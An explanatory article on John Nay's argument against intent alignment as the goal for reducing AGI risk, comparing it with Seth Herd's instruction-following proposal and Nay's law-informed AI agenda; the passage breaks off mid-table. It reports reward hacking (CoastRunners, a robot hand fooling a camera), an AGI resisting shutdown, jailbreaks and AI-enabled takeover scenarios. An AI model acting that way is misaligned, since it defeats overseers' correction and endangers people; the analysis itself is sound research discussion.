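# John Nay's case against intent alignment as the goal for reducing existential risk from AI

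## What did Nay argue, and what was he arguing against?

John Nay is a researcher in legal informatics, the application of computing to legal texts and processes. In October 2022, as a fellow at Stanford University's CodeX centre, he posted a short essay on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, two websites that host much of the debate about catastrophic risks from AI. In *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction*, he argued that most people trying to make advanced AI safe were working on the wrong problem, which was how to get an AI to do what its user wants. Nay thought that solving this problem would leave the danger high and might even raise it. He wanted them to work on AI that acts on values a whole society has settled on by democratic means.

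Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Existential risk (x-risk) is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An AI's principal is the person or body it acts for, as a client is a lawyer's principal. Alignment, loosely, is the match between what an AI pursues and what somebody wants it to pursue. Nay disagrees with supporters of intent alignment about who that somebody should be.

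The essay appeared soon after two related pieces by Nay. *Law Informs Code* (2022), a long paper, came out in September, and a Northwestern University law journal printed it the following spring. It sets out an agenda for teaching AI legal knowledge and reasoning so that it can work out what people mean and what their society values. On 21 October, Nay presented the idea on the forums in *AGI misalignment x-risk may be lower due to an overlooked goal specification technology* (2022), with law as the overlooked technology. Five days later, he linked the intent-alignment essay in the comments under that post.

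A handful of people commented on the essay on LessWrong, and Nay answered most of them, but no literature developed around it. The agenda behind it fared better. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, cite Nay's 2022 work among the early proposals for using law in the design of AI. The paper's many authors include Iason Gabriel and Cullen O'Keefe, the two people Nay's essay relies on most for its definitions.

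### Intent alignment

Nay took his account of the term from O'Keefe's *Law-Following AI*, a sequence of posts from August 2022 which proposes that AI systems obey the law even when their principal would prefer otherwise. O'Keefe had gathered the definitions used by well-known researchers and noticed that nearly all of them describe a relation between one human, H, and that human's AI agent, A. Jan Leike and colleagues ask how to create agents that behave as the user intends. Amanda Askell and colleagues define alignment as the degree to which two agents rank outcomes the same way. Paul Christiano considers an AI aligned when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do", and Richard Ngo endorses that wording.

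These definitions differ in substance. Askell's measures agreement about outcomes, so two strangers with the same tastes would score well on it even if neither served the other. Christiano's is about motive, and the name "intent alignment" fits it best. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) explains Christiano's definition with a human assistant who buys apples for H, wrongly believing that H prefers them to oranges. The assistant is still aligned because it was trying to get H what H wants. Knowing more would make the assistant better at its job but no more aligned. An aligned AI can likewise misread an instruction, miss a harmful side effect, or even build an unaligned AI by accident.

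Christiano deliberately kept the definition narrow. It covers getting an AI to try to do the right thing, but not working out which thing is right. Christiano wrote that a broader definition would be defensible, but would include problems that are much less urgent and probably need quite different techniques. He was defining one area of work, while Nay, who quotes him, objects to treating that area as the goal.

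Christiano gave the same definition in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). He first describes an AI that is trying to do what "you" want and, a few sentences later, an AI that is trying to do what "we" want. The switch is harmless with one user and one machine, but it matters in the world Nay's essay is about, where "we" want incompatible things.

For a finer division Nay turned to Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things an AI could align with and finds a difficulty in each:

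1. **Instructions.** The agent does what the person tells it to do. King Midas got exactly what he asked for. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent that researchers had trained to maximise its score circled endlessly, scoring well and never finishing the race.
2. **Expressed intentions.** The agent does what the person means. This takes a good grasp of language and culture, and the person may still mean something foolish or cruel.
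3. **Revealed preferences.** The agent infers what the person wants from how the person behaves. Many different sets of goals fit the same behaviour, and behaviour in ordinary life says little about emergencies. People also want things that harm them, and people who have had little learn to want little.
4. **Informed preferences.** The agent does what the person would want if rational and well informed. A rational, well-informed person can still want to hurt somebody.
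5. **Interest or well-being.** The agent does what is objectively best for the person. Stealing may be in someone's interest, which does not entitle them to steal.
6. **Values.** The agent does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. That leaves open which values, and who picks them.

Nay follows O'Keefe in counting the first five targets as types of intent alignment, since each concerns only H and A. The grouping is imprecise. An AI that refuses its user a cigarette to protect the user's lungs is serving the user's interest against the user's intention, and Christiano's definition would hardly cover it. The sixth target also includes an AI that acts on one individual's moral beliefs, which is no more societal than the other five. But Nay cares about how many people's wishes count, and in the first five targets only one person's do.

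Gabriel had already argued in 2020 that there may be reasons to limit the role of intentions, however well an AI follows them, and that the central task is to find a fair way of choosing principles among people who disagree about morality. He did not settle on one method. Nay went further, arguing that legislatures and courts already run a fair procedure.

### Societal alignment

Nay's alternative target, which he calls "societal-AGI alignment", is AI that has internalised a regularly updated set of shared values. These values come from two human institutions, democratic deliberation and authoritative ways of resolving conflicts. Nay insists that people must run both without AI, because those who lose a dispute have to accept the outcome, and he thinks only democratic procedures get that acceptance. He adds that such institutions are well developed in the United States, the country he thought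 most likely to produce AGI.

Nay gives two examples of what societal alignment could look like, and only one of them passes his own test. One example is coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The AI would repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole and act on the desires that converge. Nay calls this a non-democratic version of societal alignment. He doesn't explain why, but presumably it is because an AI does the calculation and nobody votes on the result, even though everyone's interests are included.

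Nay's democratic version is law-informed AI, which would learn a society's values from legislation, regulation, court opinions and feedback from legal experts. It would treat law as evidence of what people want, apart from any penalty for breaking it. In *Law Informs Code*, Nay admits that law reflects past political power and aggregates human values imperfectly, but he defends it as the most democratic record of those values available.

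### Three claims

The essay runs several assertions together, and they are worth separating because the evidence for each is different.

Nay's first claim is that solving intent alignment would not lower existential risk enough. He argues that many people with conflicting wishes would each command a superhumanly capable agent, and that no human means of settling conflicts could keep up. He adds that the risk "may" even end up higher than it would have been otherwise. This is a much stronger claim, since he opens the essay by calling the risk from AGI already high.

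The second claim compares two futures. Nay writes it as an inequality between conditional probabilities:

$$P(\text{misalignment x-risk} \mid \text{intent-aligned AGI}) \gg P(\text{misalignment x-risk} \mid \text{societally-aligned AGI})$$

Nay's inequality means that the chance of an existential catastrophe from misalignment is far greater if AGI does what individual users want than if it acts on society's values. He doesn't estimate either probability. Both probabilities assume that somebody has solved a very hard technical problem, so the inequality doesn't compare either future with one in which AGI pursues goals that nobody chose.

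Nay uses "misalignment" in an unusual sense in that formula. By Christiano's definition, an AI that serves its own principal against everybody else is perfectly aligned. Nay counts it as misaligned with everybody else, and he expects this mismatch between many AI systems and many people to turn catastrophic. A reader who keeps to the narrower usage would call the same danger conflict or misuse. The choice of name doesn't change the size of the danger, but it explains some of the misunderstanding in the comments.

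Third, Nay argues that the risk is higher if researchers solve intent alignment before societal alignment. People with intent-aligned AGI would suddenly gain a great deal of power, and their advantage over others would probably compound. Societal alignment would mean giving some of that power up, so they would have a motive to obstruct it. If societal alignment is solved first, Nay expects societally aligned AGI to help prevent intent-aligned AGIs, or at least to limit the harm they do.

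This claim conflicts with ordinary research practice. Nay says that alignment researchers assume, usually without stating it, that intent alignment will help them get to societal alignment later. At least one overview of the field had stated it: *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) says that alignment with instructions and intentions may be an important stepping stone. Like Nay, it holds that intentions are too narrow a final target, and it says that people need to agree collectively on principles for AI. So someone could fully accept Nay's first claim and still think that the intent work should come first. Nay answers that intent alignment would be a stepping stone only if everyone with access to intent-aligned AGI had the same intentions, or at least no major conflicts.

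Nay told a commenter that if his arguments are valid, technical research that brings intent-aligned AGI closer is a net negative. This is in tension with his paper from the month before. *Law Informs Code* devotes one of its main parts to what he calls human-AI alignment, using the law of contracts and of fiduciary duty (the duty to serve another person's interests loyally) to help an AI understand what its principal wants. A separate part, on public law, deals with society. Nay treats the two as complementary uses of law in the paper, but in the essay he argues that survival depends on which comes first.

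### Was the field pursuing intent alignment?

The premise looks about right for 2022. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* observed in 2021 that research tended to focus on the instructions, intentions or preferences of a single human operator, and Gabriel's discussion of the six targets deals mainly with one person and one agent. A LessWrong commenter who had written a paper on alignment with several stakeholders agreed with Nay that the community "massively overlooked" such work. The commenter's explanation was that the work is less interesting technically and that many researchers would rather not think about a problem in which several stakeholders might get angry with them. That is one person's opinion, and Christiano gave a more respectable reason for the narrow focus, which was urgency.

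Practice in 2026 is harder to classify. Kolt and colleagues describe the main approaches behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as steering systems to follow users' instructions, advance developers' interests and avoid harmful behaviour. Only the first of these aims is intent alignment with the user. They also find that most techniques train systems to comply with company policies or satisfy individual users' revealed preferences, rather than to serve broad societal interests. Some experiments go in the direction Nay wanted, such as collecting preferences from demographically varied groups or drawing principles from public deliberation. Kolt and colleagues leave open how far these methods will be used in large-scale deployment.

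Developers' descriptions of the behaviour they want show the mixture in detail. OpenAI published the latest version of its description, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values. The others are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company calls faithfulness to intent "the foundation of this approach" in a statement that Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reproduces. But OpenAI sets boundaries on that intent. Developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer.

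OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives two examples of how the ranking works. If a user asks for help making a bomb, the hard safety boundary takes precedence. If a user asks the model to roast them, the request generally overrides the default policy against abuse, which has lower authority. All of this describes how the models are meant to behave, and OpenAI concedes that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes that line for firms building on the models.

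Law does appear among the boundaries. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new text with the old and reports that the account of what top-level rules are for now gives more weight to preventing violations of "applicable laws". This limits what users can ask for, but it falls well short of an AI that takes its values from the law. By Mowshowitz's account, the Spec's new list of risks names manipulation by third parties, failures originating in the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. The conflict Nay feared can arise without any of these, when a large number of people have clashing wishes and AIs that carry them out well.

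Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's Model Spec is the constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz says the constitution emphasises character and virtue, while the Model Spec relies on rules of action. Neither approach is pure intent alignment or societal alignment in Nay's sense, and his two-way choice has no obvious place for an AI that serves its user within limits set by its manufacturer. Kolt and colleagues complain that the choice of principles for such documents is often opaque and gets too little public input or scrutiny. Nay would agree with the new Model Spec's warning against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose", but he would also ask why OpenAI should set the limits.

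## Would the risk stay high if every AI did what its user wanted?

Nay's argument begins where most alignment researchers hope to finish. Suppose they have solved intent alignment completely, and no AI pursues a goal that its user didn't give it. In *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction*, Nay gets from there to catastrophe in five steps, with H again the human and A the human's AI:

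1. A carries out H's intentions with superhuman intelligence and skill.
2. There are many Hs and many As.
3. The Hs have conflicting preferences about each other's behaviour and about the world, so the As have conflicting aims too.
4. The As act far too quickly for any existing human process to resolve the conflicts. No A can do the job instead, because people would accept the outcome only from a democratic procedure.
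5. The conflicts are therefore likely to spiral out of control, and among agents this powerful that could be existential for humanity.

One LessWrong commenter disputed the conflict in step 3, arguing that every human intention includes an unspoken wish not to disrupt social order, so sufficiently strong intent alignment already implies societal alignment. Somebody who asks an AI to clone a strawberry, for example, also wants to stay healthy and doesn't want traffic to stop. Nay answered that plenty of people do intend to disrupt social order or harm others, and the commenter didn't disagree. The unspoken wish probably prevents a lot of accidental conflict, but it doesn't stop users who mean to win at somebody else's expense, and Nay's argument may need only a few of them.

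Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, make the point more exact. They call the group whose goals an AGI serves its alignment target. The AGI gives no weight to the aims of people outside the target, so nothing limits how badly it may frustrate them. Friederich (2023), in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*, had argued that an AGI which always does what its operators want would itself create catastrophic risks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung refine this argument, replying that the conclusion doesn't follow from the concept of alignment alone. If the target includes every being whose interests count morally, nobody is left outside it. This supports Nay's proposal to widen the target. But they also list ways to avoid the risk that he doesn't consider, such as AGI that runs on learned habits instead of planning, or AGI with bounded goals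 ("have fun tonight" as opposed to "maximize pleasure").

### Speed and consent

The claim about speed in step 4 is plausible. A lawsuit takes months or years, and a statute often takes longer. The claim about consent is weaker. People regularly accept decisions that nobody voted on because they agreed to the procedure beforehand and courts will enforce the result. Two firms that take a dispute to a private arbitrator do this. Two users who would both rather settle than fight could tell their AIs to negotiate, and intent-aligned AIs would do it.

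*Liberalism Forever* (2026) questions whether ordinary institutions will fall behind. It argues that people who worry about the far future underrate free markets that democracies govern to fix market failures. It gives the example of Marx, who saw real pressures in industrial capitalism, projected them forward and predicted a crisis that didn't come. This is a fair warning against extrapolation, but industrialisation took generations, so parliaments had time to respond. Nay, however, worries about agents that act before a parliament can meet.

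Nay's own remedy may also be too slow. If legislatures and courts can't act fast enough to resolve a conflict between AIs, they may not be able to set the values needed to settle a new conflict in time. The best answer available to him is that people deliberate in advance and AIs absorb the result, then apply it at machine speed when they come into conflict, just as drivers at a junction already know who gives way and don't need to wait for a ruling.

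That works for junctions because somebody foresaw them. In an unforeseen case, two AIs trained on the same values may interpret them differently, as opposing lawyers do with the same statute, and someone or something has to choose between the interpretations. If an AI chooses, that is the AI-run conflict resolution Nay ruled out. If people choose, the AIs have to stop and wait, and developers could build the same pause into intent-aligned AIs. Legal standards, which leave judgement to the case, may reduce this problem without eliminating it. Shared values would still make conflicts rarer and smaller, and people would have agreed to the rules beforehand. These are real advantages of societal alignment, but they aren't enough to support Nay's claim that the risk is "far greater" under intent alignment.

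The five steps also apply if "humans" is replaced with "societies." An American AGI and a Chinese AGI, each aligned with its own society's values, could come into conflict with no common legislature above them.

### From conflict to catastrophe

Nay asserts that uncontrolled conflict could be existential but doesn't describe how. Two years later, Seth Herd, a frequent writer on alignment at LessWrong, described a way it could happen even if every AI were perfectly intent-aligned. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Herd expects the first AGIs to take orders and more and more people to control one that can improve itself. In his scenario, somebody eventually tells theirs to hide, improve itself and take over. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played once, with a growing number of players. All of them would do better if everybody held back, but each has reason to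 strike before the others do, and whoever strikes first probably wins.

The answer depends largely on whether the first to strike wins. One commenter thought that only biotechnology came close to favouring attackers so heavily. Another saw a tension in the post, since Herd also doubts that the first AGI will perform a "pivotal act", a move that stops anybody else from building one. If a first strike can defeat every rival, it can presumably do that too. Someone conceded this in reply but added that a successful strike could still be bloody, and that the worst person might launch it. Somebody else pointed out that all the players would have superhuman advisers, which ought to warn them about a mutually ruinous race. After the discussion, Herd concluded that humanity could survive a handful of superhuman AIs under a few governments, though not indefinitely. Herd's precedent is the nuclear standoff,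 which has had only nine participants.

A commenter on another of Herd's posts was less worried, observing that no single agent has ever beaten all the others, even as technology advanced, and that compromise usually takes fewer resources than conquest. Herd replied that people cooperate partly because their abilities are so similar, whereas AGIs could expand theirs. Herd compared this to chess where one of the moves is to add new powers to your pieces. Experience with the old game then tells you little about the new one. That seems right, but it is a reason for uncertainty and doesn't show that conflict would end in ruin.

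The danger may not require conflict between AIs. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) imagines a doomsday cultist asking a superintelligent AI for a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. He bases the example on Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that made sarin and attempted several chemical and biological attacks. It needs only one human and one obedient AI, so it reaches Nay's conclusion in fewer steps than his own argument does. An AI aligned with societal values would refuse the request. But Nielsen doubts that refusals last, and he cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful with pandemic agents. The same training would presumably work on a societally aligned model if its developers published it. Nielsen therefore attributes the danger to the power that superintelligence gives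 people, whatever any single system is aligned with.

### Does it matter which problem is solved first?

Nay argues for solving societal alignment first because he predicts that the first people to hold intent-aligned AGI would see their advantage compound and would obstruct societal alignment to keep it.

The compounding has a simple mathematical form. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if growth is super-exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, a small lead becomes proportionally larger even when everybody follows the same path. Take two countries on one path, the second a year behind the first. Under exponential growth the ratio between them never changes. Now let output follow the curve $x(t) = 1/(T-t)$, which shoots off to infinity at date $T$. With time in years, the leader's output divided by the follower's is

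$$\frac{x(t)}{x(t-1)} = 1 + \frac{1}{T-t}$$

Ten years before $T$, the leader is 10% ahead. One year before, it is twice as large, and one month before, it is thirteen times as large. No real economy would follow the curve to its end, but a period of such growth would be enough to turn a head start into dominance.

The motive to obstruct is also plausible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites work by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on whether a small group could use AI to seize power. It warns that automated militaries could make coups more likely and that AI loyal to a dictator could perform key functions of the state. Fewer soldiers and officials could then refuse an order. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how voters keep a government in line by threatening to remove it, while the government can restrict voters, for instance by limiting free speech, and use AI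 in ways that they can't. This supports Nay's fear but weakens his remedy, because an AI that takes its values from a country's lawmaking would continue to do so after someone had taken control of the lawmakers.

So far this shows only that intent-aligned AGI in a few hands would be dangerous. Nay's case also requires that societal alignment can be solved first, and his exchange with another LessWrong commenter makes that doubtful. The commenter said some researchers focus on intent alignment because they suspect that a sufficiently powerful AI, trained by current methods, couldn't faithfully pursue any goal, and would end up seeking power or gaming its reward whatever its developers asked for. The commenter's example was Eliezer Yudkowsky's strawberry problem, which is to get an AI to build two strawberries identical down to the cell without anything weird or disruptive happening. Nay replied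 that this difficulty applies just as much to societal alignment. He thought it might even be worse for intent alignment, because one person's goals are less comprehensive and less carefully crafted.

The reply preserves Nay's comparison of the two end states, since both assume that somebody has overcome the difficulty, but it weakens his case for working on societal alignment first. If both targets require solving the same hard technical problem, nobody can reach societal alignment without solving it, and anybody who has solved it can align an AGI with the law or with their chief executive's wishes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make the related point that existing techniques are so general that people can use them to change a model's behaviour even after its developers have aligned it with everyone's goals. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which describes fine-tuning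 a model on feedback from another language model, acknowledges that its method also makes it easier to train "pernicious systems". People could therefore deploy societally aligned AGI first, but it is hard to see how they could do the research on societal alignment first.

### A few owners or many?

Nay worries about too many people having powerful AIs in his five steps, and about too few having them in his argument about order. Two commenters each saw one of these situations as the solution.

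One commenter suggested that "wide open decentralized distribution of AI" could keep power out of a few hands without full societal alignment. The other imagined a thoughtful, altruistic team whose AGI helps it think through ethics, so that it quickly reaches the conclusions it would have reached after much longer reflection, then acts on them. This second commenter admitted that Nay's worry would be serious if corporations and bad actors could all get hold of intent alignment, and saw a possible argument for keeping a solution secret. Nay noticed that the first commenter's solution was wide distribution, which the second considered dangerous. He guessed that the world would land somewhere between balanced, open distribution and ownership by a group of "very conscientious philosopher-AI-researchers".

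That guess fits a 2025 estimate, cited in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of companies' use of language models through programming interfaces. But other developers soon match the leaders' abilities. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, an EA Forum post about Anthropic's Mythos model, predicts that competitors' models and eventually open models will be able to attack computer systems about as well. As these abilities spread, a coordinated attack on important digital infrastructure takes fewer people and less expertise. A small group wouldn't have to overpower a state if it could cause enough disruption at the right moment. On this account, wide distribution could make some kinds of coup easier, the opposite of what the first commenter hoped.

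*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor diffuse power is automatically safe, and that the outcome depends on factors such as accountability and whether people can contest decisions. It also argues that anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentrated power should explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Nay cites speed as the reason correction would fail, but he says much less about how the influence becomes harmful.

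The thoughtful team's effect on the risk depends on who is in it. A commenter on Herd's work doubted that AI which follows instructions can make people wiser than they want to be, because people will reward it for telling them what they like to hear and find reasons to distrust the rest. Herd expects those in charge of the first AGIs to be more sensible than the average user, but also fears that vicious people are over-represented among leaders.

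### Herd's case for following instructions

Herd (2024) shares much of Nay's diagnosis but draws the opposite conclusion about what to build. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* proposes an AGI whose central goal is to do what its principal means and to check before doing anything consequential. It would behave like a good employee who is told to open a European division and consults the boss before spending the budget. The employee would also ask before clearing the boss's diary, even when certain that the boss needs a holiday.

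Herd sees several advantages in this target. People don't have to solve ethics before switching the AGI on. It stops when told to, and while it is still fairly weak, people can ask it how it would interpret a command and retrain it if they dislike the answer. The plan relies on the AGI taking months or years to go from roughly human to superhuman ability. Herd concedes that the risks might rule the plan out if the change came much faster.

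Herd also concedes Nay's main point, acknowledging that instruction-following makes power struggles worse and may put AGI into more people's hands. Herd thought the most likely outcome was that "we succeed at technical alignment but fail at societal alignment". Herd's proposed solution, in *Intent alignment as a stepping-stone to value alignment*, also from 2024, is to have a superintelligent instruction-following AGI work out how to align AI with human values. Nay warned against this sequence, and it works only if the people giving the instructions want the answer and nobody hostile takes control before they get it.

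By 2025 Herd had become less optimistic. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* revises Herd's case and rates the approach as harder than before but more likely to be tried. One new worry is that an AGI trained to complete its latest instruction has a reason to stop anyone from changing that instruction or shutting it down. Herd's patch is a ranked list of standing orders that puts shutdown on command first, openness to new instructions second, and the task itself third. Herd admits that it feels like "a clumsy hack". Another worry is jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get past a model's restrictions. If that still works on AGI, anyone who knows the trick can control it.

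A commenter on this revision raised Nay's objection again, complaining that instruction-following does nothing about conflicts between principals and that training a model to refuse bad requests only teaches it to refuse by reflex. The commenter argued that a model needs values to judge a novel request, because it has to weigh the consequences for other people. Herd agreed that such a model would need a good grasp of human values and accepted that developers might combine instruction-following with value alignment. Between the two, Herd would still probably choose instruction-following for the first AGI, but protested that nobody should be building one yet.

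### The better end state and the better bet

Herd and Nay could agree about which future is safer and still disagree about what to work on, because a safer future may also be harder to reach. Some invented numbers make this clear. Suppose the risk of existential catastrophe is 50% if researchers solve neither problem, 20% if they solve intent alignment and 5% if they solve societal alignment. Suppose also that work on intent alignment succeeds half the time and work on societal alignment one time in ten. The expected risks are then

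$$\text{intent work: } 0.5 \times 20\% + 0.5 \times 50\% = 35\%$$

$$\text{societal work: } 0.1 \times 5\% + 0.9 \times 50\% = 45.5\%$$

In this example, the risk under intent alignment is four times the risk under societal alignment, much as Nay's inequality requires, but intent alignment is still the better thing to work on. Working on societal alignment would be an equally good choice only if its chance of success were one in three.

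Nobody knows how likely Nay's proposal is to succeed. In the discussion under Herd's *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion*, one participant thought that aligning AI with all of humanity's values was mostly impossible, because people's preferences contradict each other. Another replied that the sensible target was a political compromise that most people could accept. Nay's proposal has this more modest aim, so an estimate of one in ten may be too pessimistic.

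The result changes a good deal if intent alignment lowers the risk by less, or raises it, as Nay suggests it may. The table keeps the other invented numbers as they were:

| Risk if intent alignment is solved | Expected risk after intent work | Expected risk after societal work |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 45.5% |
| 41% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| 60% | 55% | 45.5% |

If the risk under intent alignment is 60%, solving intent alignment makes the world less safe than failing to solve it, so doing nothing is better than working on it. But Nay's argument doesn't depend on a risk that high. With these numbers, societal work is the better choice once the risk under intent alignment passes 41%, even though just above that level, solving intent alignment would still make the world somewhat safer.

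Whether the real figure is nearer 20% or 60% depends on how the risk of an AI takeover compares with the risk of catastrophic misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that alignment tends to reduce takeover risk but increase misuse risk, because people can't carry out elaborate plans with an AGI that won't obey them. They consider both risks severe and don't claim to know which is larger. If they are right, intent alignment could raise the total risk, as Nay suggests, but he gives no reason to think that the added misuse would outweigh the takeovers prevented.

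The calculation also treats the two kinds of work as separate projects, which is doubtful if they share a technical core. Suppose instead that researchers solve the core half the time, and that whoever has the solution then chooses the target. If they always choose their own intentions, the expected risk is 35% when intent alignment leaves a risk of 20%, and 55% when it leaves 60%. If they always choose society's values, the expected risk is 27.5% in both cases. The order of research no longer affects the result, which now depends on how likely the people holding the solution are to give up the power to use it for themselves.

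## How would an AI learn society's values from law?

In *Law Informs Code*, Nay proposes that AI learn a society's values from contracts, statutes, regulations and court opinions, which already record what people expect from one another. He restated the proposal in September 2025 in a shorter paper, *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information*.

### The gaps in any instruction

In reinforcement learning, an AI agent in some situation, or state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that rates the action. Training makes highly rated actions more likely. A complete account of what people want would therefore be a list giving a value to every action in every state, which would be too long for anyone to write. If fifty yes-or-no facts were enough to describe a situation, and the agent always had ten possible actions, the list would need $10 \times 2^{50}$ entries, more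 than ten quadrillion. Developers rate a tiny sample and hope that the agent generalises sensibly to the rest.

Agents often exploit whatever the rating leaves out, as the one in CoastRunners did. In one of Nay's examples, researchers were training a robot hand to grasp a ball. A person judged the attempts through a camera, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping. A better reward would fix this once somebody noticed it, but experienced researchers hadn't predicted it, even in a simple task with one hand and one ball. Nay also cites experiments in which more capable agents scored higher on a flawed reward while doing worse at what people wanted.

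Lawyers have long dealt with a similar problem, which they call the incomplete contract. Two firms that sign a ten-year supply agreement can't foresee every strike or shortage, just as a legislature can't foresee every case its statute will cover. The firms sign anyway, because courts have established ways of filling the gaps. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared this problem to AI in 2019 and concluded that the main need was for AI that can replicate human thinking. Nay makes the same comparison but looks instead to the legal tools and records that people have built up while filling gaps in real contracts.

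### Law as information

Law carries information apart from its penalties. A ban on using a phone while driving suggests that legislators consider it dangerous, and an AI can use that information even if nobody could fine it. The law on which side of the road to use expresses no moral view, but it still helps an AI predict what other drivers will do. Nay places the idea in the tradition of Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American judge who described law as a prediction of what courts will do. That description suits language models fairly well, since they learn by predicting text.

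Nay sets aside the enforcement of law against AI systems or their developers, which he regards as a separate subject ("Law Governs Code"). In an article he cites, the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey also point out that a robot, unlike most people, has no built-in wish to avoid prison and responds to a penalty only if somebody has included the penalty in its calculations.

Nay sees a further advantage in leaving enforcement out. People negotiating a contract hold back information to get a better deal, and later they may calculate whether breaking it and paying damages would be cheaper than keeping it. An AI that uses the contract purely as a guide to its principal's wishes has no reason to do either. But this holds only if the AI has no competing aims of its own, and building such an AI is a large part of the alignment problem.

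This use of law gives Nay another reason to keep AI out of lawmaking. If AIs helped make law, an AI that learned from new statutes might be learning the preferences of other AIs.

### What the principal wants

Nay uses private law, such as contract law, to help an AI understand the person it works for. He treats the goal that person gives the AI as a contract between them, which will always have gaps. Courts often fill such gaps with standards like "reasonable" and "material", and Nay would have AI systems use these ready-made standards too.

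A rule fixes conduct in advance, whereas what a standard requires has to be judged in each case. "Do not drive more than 60 miles per hour" is a rule. In Nay's example, a driver who obeys it gets a passenger to hospital too late to be saved. The drafter could add an exception for emergencies, but would then have to define an emergency and say how fast is too fast on ice. The standard "drive reasonably" lets the driver take all this into account, but nobody knows in advance exactly what a standard will require.

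Rules are also less exact than they look. In an experiment Nay cites, 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce simple speed limits. When the researchers ran the programs on the same driving data, the programs issued significantly different numbers and types of tickets. Many laws combine a rule with a standard. In many US states, for example, a court must find a driver intoxicated above a set blood-alcohol level, but uses its judgement at lower levels.

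Nay compares a rule to a hand-written if-then statement, which needs no training data but is brittle, and a standard to a model that learns from many examples and gives approximate answers. An AI could study how courts have applied "reasonable" and use what it learns before it acts, whereas people often find out what was reasonable only when a court rules on an accident. The AI would still be guessing what a court would decide, and its guess would be least reliable in the unfamiliar cases for which Nay wants standards.

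A standard can fill a gap in a contract, but contract law still lets each side pursue its own interests. Nay therefore turns to fiduciary duty, which binds people such as trustees, company directors and investment advisers because they know or control more than the people they serve. Its two main parts are the duty of care, which corresponds to an AI's ability to do useful work, and the duty of loyalty, which corresponds to its faithful pursuit of human ends. Loyalty becomes a bigger concern as AI becomes more capable.

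An AI could learn from a legal rule that nobody enforces against it, such as one default in fiduciary law. Any gain that a fiduciary makes through the relationship belongs to the principal unless the two have agreed otherwise. The better informed party would normally profit by keeping quiet, but under this default a fiduciary who wants a share has to reveal the opportunity and ask for it. An AI that had learned the principle would disclose a conflict of interest even if its instructions didn't mention one.

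### What to avoid doing to everyone else

Fiduciary duty protects only the principal, and Nay doesn't think developers can simply extend it to everyone, because people want incompatible things. He turns to public law, which in his usage sets terms for society as a whole, and expects an AI to learn from it mainly what not to do.

Nay's case for treating statutes as evidence of public values relies on the legal scholar Richard McAdams. Legislators risk their jobs if they misjudge public opinion, so they have a reason to find out what voters think. Legislation also covers local and obscure matters that pollsters never ask about. Because legislatures revise the law, an AI that kept up with it would pick up changes in values without its developers having to decide on them.

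Nay describes the division of labour between private and public law in words, but it is easier to see in symbols. In state $s$, the AI chooses the action $a$ that solves

$$\max_{a} V_P(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a \in L(s)$$

Here $V_P$ is the value of the action to the principal, which the AI estimates with the help of contracts, standards and fiduciary duty. $L(s)$ is the set of actions that public law permits in state $s$. Two AIs whose principals want incompatible things would still compete, but within the same legal limits.

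In Nay's proposal, public law only limits what an AI may do, so an AI that had learned it thoroughly might still not know what to do for society. Nay acknowledges in the 2025 paper that it is unclear how much an AI can learn from public policy about which goals to pursue to improve the world. The societal part of his agenda is narrower than the phrase "aligned with society's values" suggests, because an AI could satisfy it by doing nothing.

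### Turning court decisions into training data

Nay's proposed training begins with self-supervised learning, the method that gives language models their general knowledge. A program hides part of a text, the model predicts the missing part, and the program corrects the model based on its error. This repeats billions of times, and nobody has to label the text. Nay would apply this method to large collections of legal documents, which have more structure than blog posts but less than computer code.

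Lawyers would then give feedback on the model's answers. Nay counts more than 1.3 million lawyers in the United States, but their time is too expensive to have them label all the data. He would therefore use their labels mainly to check models trained on much larger datasets.

Court decisions connect the legal text with behaviour. Nay would turn each one into a record of the situation, the options, the action somebody took, the ruling and a reward. *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1963, is a convenient example because Nay cites it for the duties of investment advisers. A record of it might look like this:

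| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Situation | An adviser publishes share recommendations that can move prices. Its clients expect disinterested advice. |
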